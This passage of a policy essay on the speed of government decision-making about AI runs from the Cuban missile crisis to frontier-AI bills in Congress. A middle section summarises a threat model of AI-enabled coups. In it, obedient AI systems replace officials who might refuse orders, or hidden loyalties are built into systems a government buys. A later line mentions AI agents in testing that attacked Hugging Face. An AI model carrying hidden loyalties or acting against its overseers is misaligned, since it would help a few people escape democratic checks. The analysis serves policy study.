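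Over the next few days the blockade changed from an addition to the air strike into a substitute for it. McNamara, an early advocate of an air attack, came to support the blockade, according to the JFK Library. On 21 October Kennedy's commanders were still planning an invasion within seven days of an air attack, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Kennedy announced the blockade as a "quarantine" the next day. On 26 October he told his advisers that it would not remove the missiles, and that they would have to trade for their removal or go in and get them, as the Miller Center's *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council* (2023) records. Two days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them, after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

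In an interview that December, Kennedy said that if they had had to act in the first 24 hours, they would probably not have "chosen as prudently as we finally did". About 15 advisers took part and often changed their minds, according to the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962). Kennedy also liked the quarantine because it left room for stronger measures if it failed, which is the kind of flexibility Collingridge favoured. An air strike would have left much less room for weaker measures afterwards.

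President Kennedy was explaining his own success, so his account needs checking against the tapes, which are a better record than the memoirs. The historian Sheldon Stern warns on History News Network that the tapes show Robert Kennedy's book *Thirteen Days* to be unreliable. They support the president's main point, since they show that he began with a plan to bomb and ended with a trade.

But the extra time did not reveal the most important fact, that nuclear warheads were already in Cuba. On the first day McNamara thought they might not have arrived yet. An adviser to Kennedy later wrote in Time that 162 were there, which Americans learned only 30 years afterwards, and that Fidel Castro had urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons if the United States invaded. Deliberation still helped, because it produced an option that was safer even against a danger nobody in the room knew about.

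Deliberation doesn't always work either. Kennedy's advisers had months to consider the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, and he pointed out in the same interview that they had been unanimous and wrong about it.

Waiting was also dangerous in 1962, because Soviet crews were still preparing the missiles. Kennedy had time to think only because an American spy plane found the sites before they were ready. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, George calls it fortunate that officials set aside an earlier decision to avoid flights over western Cuba. If the plane had found the sites some weeks later, Kennedy might have had to choose between accepting working missiles and attacking them.

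Fast detection therefore gave him time to deliberate. This suggests a good military use for AI, which could analyse photographs in minutes and leave a president more days to consider what they mean. But an arms race could take that time away. If both sides had automated weapons that could strike within minutes, leaders would not have a week to replace a bad first idea.

Kennedy wanted time to make decisions, but he wanted the paperwork to take as little time as possible. He complained to his interviewers that papers sat on desks too long, and said that without pressure from the president, "you can wait while the world collapses". He also complained that his government had needed many weeks to agree a reply to a Soviet memorandum.

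### The need for many people's consent

Decisions are also slow because many people have to agree to them, and needing their agreement can stop a leader from abusing power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. So far, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

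Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). If AI systems that always obey replace 17 of them, the chance rises to about 73 per cent (0.9³). Real commanders watch one another, so a few refusals may spread, or fear may make everyone obey.

The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later buys. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. The researchers recommend building AI that refuses to help with illegal seizures of power, auditing systems for hidden loyalties, and giving more than one branch of government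 access to strong systems.

Slow adoption guards against some of these dangers, because a ministry staffed by people is harder to subvert than one run by obedient software. It does less to reduce the danger of exclusive access and could increase it, because the few people with strong AI have a larger advantage when most of the government has weak AI. This connects Davidson's two arguments, since slow official procurement would not restrain a clique that bypasses it.

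The protection comes from people's ability to refuse orders, and the delay is mostly a side effect. An order that waits six months in a queue and then needs one signature is slow but easy to abuse, whereas one that 20 people must approve can be quick if they are all in the building. But some checks do need time, as when a court has to hear both sides.

In the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, both the company and a court acted as checks on the government. Anthropic wanted a contract that barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued a month later. In late August a judge ruled the designation unlawful, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The company's refusal was a limited check because the Pentagon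 could turn to other suppliers. The court's check worked, but it took about half a year, and in the meantime agencies were under orders to stop using the company's products.

Enow argues that governments without such checks act quickly but make more errors. She writes that China's Covid-tracking apps wrongly flagged people and trapped millions in lockdowns, and that such mistakes accumulate when nobody can challenge them. She fears that democracies could win the AI race by giving up the institutions that made their success possible. Her examples come mostly from China, and a fair test would also count the errors of democracies. But her basic point about letting people challenge mistakes is sound, because a government that punishes complaints will learn about its mistakes later.

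How much protection slow government still provides may depend on which parts of it adopt AI first. One agency in the US health department already uses AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity programmes, according to FedScoop. The tools replace work by civil servants who might have questioned how an order applied to a particular grant, though a president is entitled to have lawful orders carried out and the tools may only save time. The Library of Congress, which serves the legislature, often gets more proposals for AI experiments than it can support, as Will reports. If presidents and ministers can review thousands of documents overnight while legislators, auditors and judges still read them one at a time, the overseers' slow adoption will weaken the check that slowness is supposed to provide.

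## Can governments prepare to act quickly without deciding hastily?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, illustrates how far governments lag behind AI by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. But in the novel, the trees debate for three days and then wreck their enemy's fortress in about a day. Several proposals would similarly have governments do the slow work early so that they can act fast later. In 1976, for example, the United States could have made the swine flu vaccine first and decided later whether to use it.

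### Radical Optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, two researchers linked to the Institute for Law & AI, advise governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but to immediately start building the ability to regulate it.

Their argument rests on five assumptions. Transformative AI may arrive within about ten years. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially if governments manage it sensibly. Nobody knows when or how it will arrive, or how best to govern it. It will eventually need some regulation, because it has military as well as civilian uses. Institutions take so long to build that a government waiting for certainty may run out of time.

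The argument depends most on the last assumption, and the EU's slow recruitment of AI experts supports it. The second is the most open to dispute, since anyone who expects advanced AI to be disastrous has little reason to be lenient with companies while officials learn. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, might reject the first. They could still accept much of the plan, because they also want governments to gather evidence.

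Winter and Bullock recommend six kinds of measures. Companies would report on their most advanced systems, and the law would protect employees who warn officials of dangers. Allied governments would share what they learn. Agencies could update legal definitions otherwise fixed in statute. Governments would build the capacity to test models before release, under voluntary and compulsory schemes. They would publish voluntary security standards to stop thieves from copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

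### What it would cost the companies

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies" and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This is nearly true of whistleblower protection, which costs an honest employer very little. Reporting costs more, and much of the cost is the same for small and large companies. If reports cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 4 per cent at one with $50 million. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, while a federal draft from this summer, the Great American AI Act, set a threshold of $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

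Good security takes far more than paperwork. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Winter and Bullock's security standards would be voluntary, so no law would force such a delay, but a standard that companies ignored would not protect anything. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the delay. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, though investors may have been reacting to other parts of the announcement.

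Compulsory testing could burden companies the most, because they might have to wait their turn. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year and each test takes a team six weeks. One team can then test between eight and nine models a year, so the government would need three teams to avoid a growing backlog. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the FDA spends on overseeing drugs, according to Kornbluh. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that a testing requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to carry it out. If taxpayers don't fund enough testers, companies will have to wait or the tests will become superficial.

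### Capacity without a commitment to act

A government's ability to regulate is similar to a financial option, the right to buy something at an agreed price, which is worth nothing if its owner never uses it. Winter and Bullock say that regulators need "appropriately flexible authorities", but none of their six measures is itself a power to stop a model.

Suppose legislators would need 12 months to agree on a new restriction, and an agency would then need 18 months to hire staff and write the rules. Building capacity early could remove most of the agency's 18 months but would not shorten the legislators' 12. If the industry gains political power as it grows, as Callander expects, agreement may also get harder while the government waits, which would make the option to restrict later less valuable.

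On the other hand, reports of dozens of dangerous incidents give legislators more reason to agree. A government that commits early may also commit to the wrong rule, as the EU could have done with its 2021 draft. Capacity alone therefore postpones the hardest decision, but it may leave people better informed when they make it. To avoid postponing it, legislators have to decide in advance what would make them act, or who may act without asking them.

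Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, later called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for AI safety so far in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. This objection is consistent with *Radical Optionality*, since the bill would prevent states from responding to a danger that Congress had missed.

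### Five legal tools and how they fail

A trigger is a threshold that legislators set in advance, so that crossing it starts some action without a new debate. American law has one for weapons programmes. If a programme's cost per unit rises 25 per cent above its current baseline, or 50 per cent above its original one, the Pentagon must cancel it unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential and meets several other conditions. The estimated cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile rose by 81 per cent, to about $141 billion, and in July 2024 the Pentagon certified the programme and continued it. The trigger forced a review and a restructuring, but it was a weak check because the department that wanted the missile also controlled the exemption.

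A trigger can also measure the wrong thing, as a limit on computing power may, and companies can stay just below any threshold the government publishes.

**Delegated rule-making.** Legislators can set a general duty and leave an expert agency to write and update the details. Agencies often finish late, so when Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, it added a penalty for delay. If the agency had no standard for a type of waste by May 1990, companies could no longer dispose of that waste on land. The agency issued its last group of standards that month. Kornbluh wants similar default rules for AI, which would take effect if regulators missed a deadline. Under such rules, a delay restricts companies instead of letting them carry on as before, so companies that would suffer have a reason to help the agency finish.

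Deadlines can also produce poor rules, and a federal court struck down some of the waste standards in 1992. The legal risk has grown since then. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law and let presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies. A quickly updated rule may therefore fail in court or change with the next president. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed giving agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each level. Six months looks optimistic, since Europe's standards bodies took more than three years to produce their first standard under the AI Act.

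An interim rule takes effect before the agency considers public comments on it. The Commerce Department used one in October 2022 to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the restrictions applied within two weeks. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, whose slower connections to other chips kept it just under the limit. The department took a year to publish a revised rule that covered it. Outside engineers might have spotted this gap in a comment period before the rule took effect, but Chinese companies could have stockpiled the better chips during that time. Interim rules can also stay in force for years because nobody finishes the permanent version.

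A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This suits a fast-changing technology, but a slow legislature may lose a law it wants to keep. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only temporarily. Renewal can also become a formality. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

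The Great American AI Act would have extended the cybersecurity law to 2035 and barred some state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). AI is changing so quickly that even a three-year ban might outlast the reasons for it.

**Emergency powers with review** let some officials act at once and justify themselves later. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft immediately, and anyone with a substantial interest can challenge the order in a federal appeals court. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after a second crash brought the number of deaths to 346. It could have done so after the first crash, in October 2018. That December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft might crash about 15 more times over the life of the fleet, but the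 agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA had the experts, a risk estimate and the legal power, so having the capacity to act quickly does not guarantee that an agency will.

Other emergency powers last too long. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later because successive presidents renewed it. British law has a stronger check, since emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. A similar limit in the United States would have made somebody defend the export controls that, as Fortune (2026) reported, kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks this summer.

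### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some of the people who build AI have also asked for a way to slow it down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for this.

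Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the employees were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. Their request is therefore close to Winter and Bullock's idea and has the same weakness, in that it doesn't specify what evidence should trigger a slowdown or who would decide. One company can't easily settle this alone, because it loses ground if it slows down and its competitors don't (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

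### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. They would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a major model or use it internally. Government or licensed private testers could block a model's training or release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. The law would also set capability thresholds that a company could not cross without matching improvements in safety.

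One recent proposal is a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors faster and faster. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and its safety and security staff can still use the new model during that time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build advanced AI first.

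A fixed wait has a larger effect as research speeds up. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model and needs that model to make any progress on the next. A 75-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 40 per cent, to 255 days. If AI cuts the building time to 20 days, the same wait lengthens the cycle to 95 days, nearly five times as long. However fast the company builds, a 75-day wait limits it to fewer than five new models a year, compared with about 26 for a 14-day wait. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using its older models during the wait. It might also make a series of small improvements, none of which counted as a much stronger model.

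Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. Even if runaway self-improvement needed six more generations of models to reach a critical level, which he considers optimistic, six such waits would add only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, long enough to pass a law like California's SB 53 but not one like the AI Act.

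Amodei's wait would also end automatically, like the 60-day drug reviews that Frances Kelsey had to keep restarting to get evidence about thalidomide. It would do much less good if Congress passed it without the other parts of the plan, because testers would need to be ready to examine the model and have the power to stop it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, but the makers of the many small custom models that businesses use cannot. He is right about fixed costs, but the plan would not apply to a small custom model unless its maker was near the frontier. His objection is stronger for a company that is catching up with Anthropic, because it would have to start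 paying for audits just as it became a serious competitor.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised Amodei's first essay on pacing in September from the opposite direction. He wants regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown that applied to everyone could preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a good reason for Congress to check the details, and Amodei agrees that only a law would bind every company. Most of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but there was still no new federal law by early December.

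### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main powers | Status on 4 December 2026 |
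|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block a release, and CAISI can limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |

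Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced FRONTIER as a bipartisan bill on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation praised that version, which would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte had not formally joined it by early December.

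Hashim and colleagues give a timetable for only one of the three, SAFE AI. The commerce secretary could order a halt in an emergency almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. At the recent rate METR measured, time horizons would double five times during that wait. The secretary could also stop a model well before the bill's tests were available to help decide which one to stop. Incident reports under state laws, along with voluntary testing, would provide some of the missing information.

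FRONTIER and MONITOR could not work fully until there were enough independent verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on an earlier blueprint, noted that a private testing industry would have to start from scratch. It suggested that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent. The shortage would be a particular problem for MONITOR, because starting its licensing rules before the verifiers were ready would hold up every new advanced model, while delaying the rules would allow models to be released without approval.

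Supporters of private verifiers expect them to adapt faster than a statute can. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, said that "freezing" perfect rules in place would not work, according to Capitol Releases. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. That accountability would be essential because, if AI companies choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

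None of the three is likely to take effect soon. None of the eleven AI bills that got through committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. If the next Congress passed SAFE AI in July 2027, most of the bill's measures would apply from January 2029. Its sponsors were still asking experts for comments in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The White House, meanwhile, has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

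### Who would move the cap?

Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, the regulator adjusts the cap on scale as its own evidence changes. Amodei's waiting period is a speed limit but not an adaptive one, because it lasts equally long whatever the tests show. His capability thresholds are closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman similarly proposed requiring companies to prove their safeguards before building systems beyond the next level of intelligence.

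SAFE AI comes closest in what it would limit. CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or how much companies put into developing them, such as computing power. Evaluators inside the companies would give CAISI almost the same evidence as the companies have. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. CAISI might change a company's limit within days if it could do so by sending a notice, but a formal rule with public comments could take a year or more. CAISI would also need a good way to measure capability, and METR's trouble with very long tasks suggests this will be difficult.

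MONITOR would move the cap one model at a time, approving each release based on verifiers' tests. The speed of approval would depend on the queue. But if only releases need approval, a company could still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which is the danger that worries Amodei most. FRONTIER is more of an emergency brake than a speed limit, since companies could go ahead unless the government stepped in.

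All three bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise both regulated and promoted nuclear power while reactors were growing in the 1960s. Kornbluh accuses the department of failing to act on a chip-smuggling case for a year, and would prefer a separate expert agency with its own funding. If the regulator did not decide on a new model, MONITOR would keep it off the market, while FRONTIER would allow its release.
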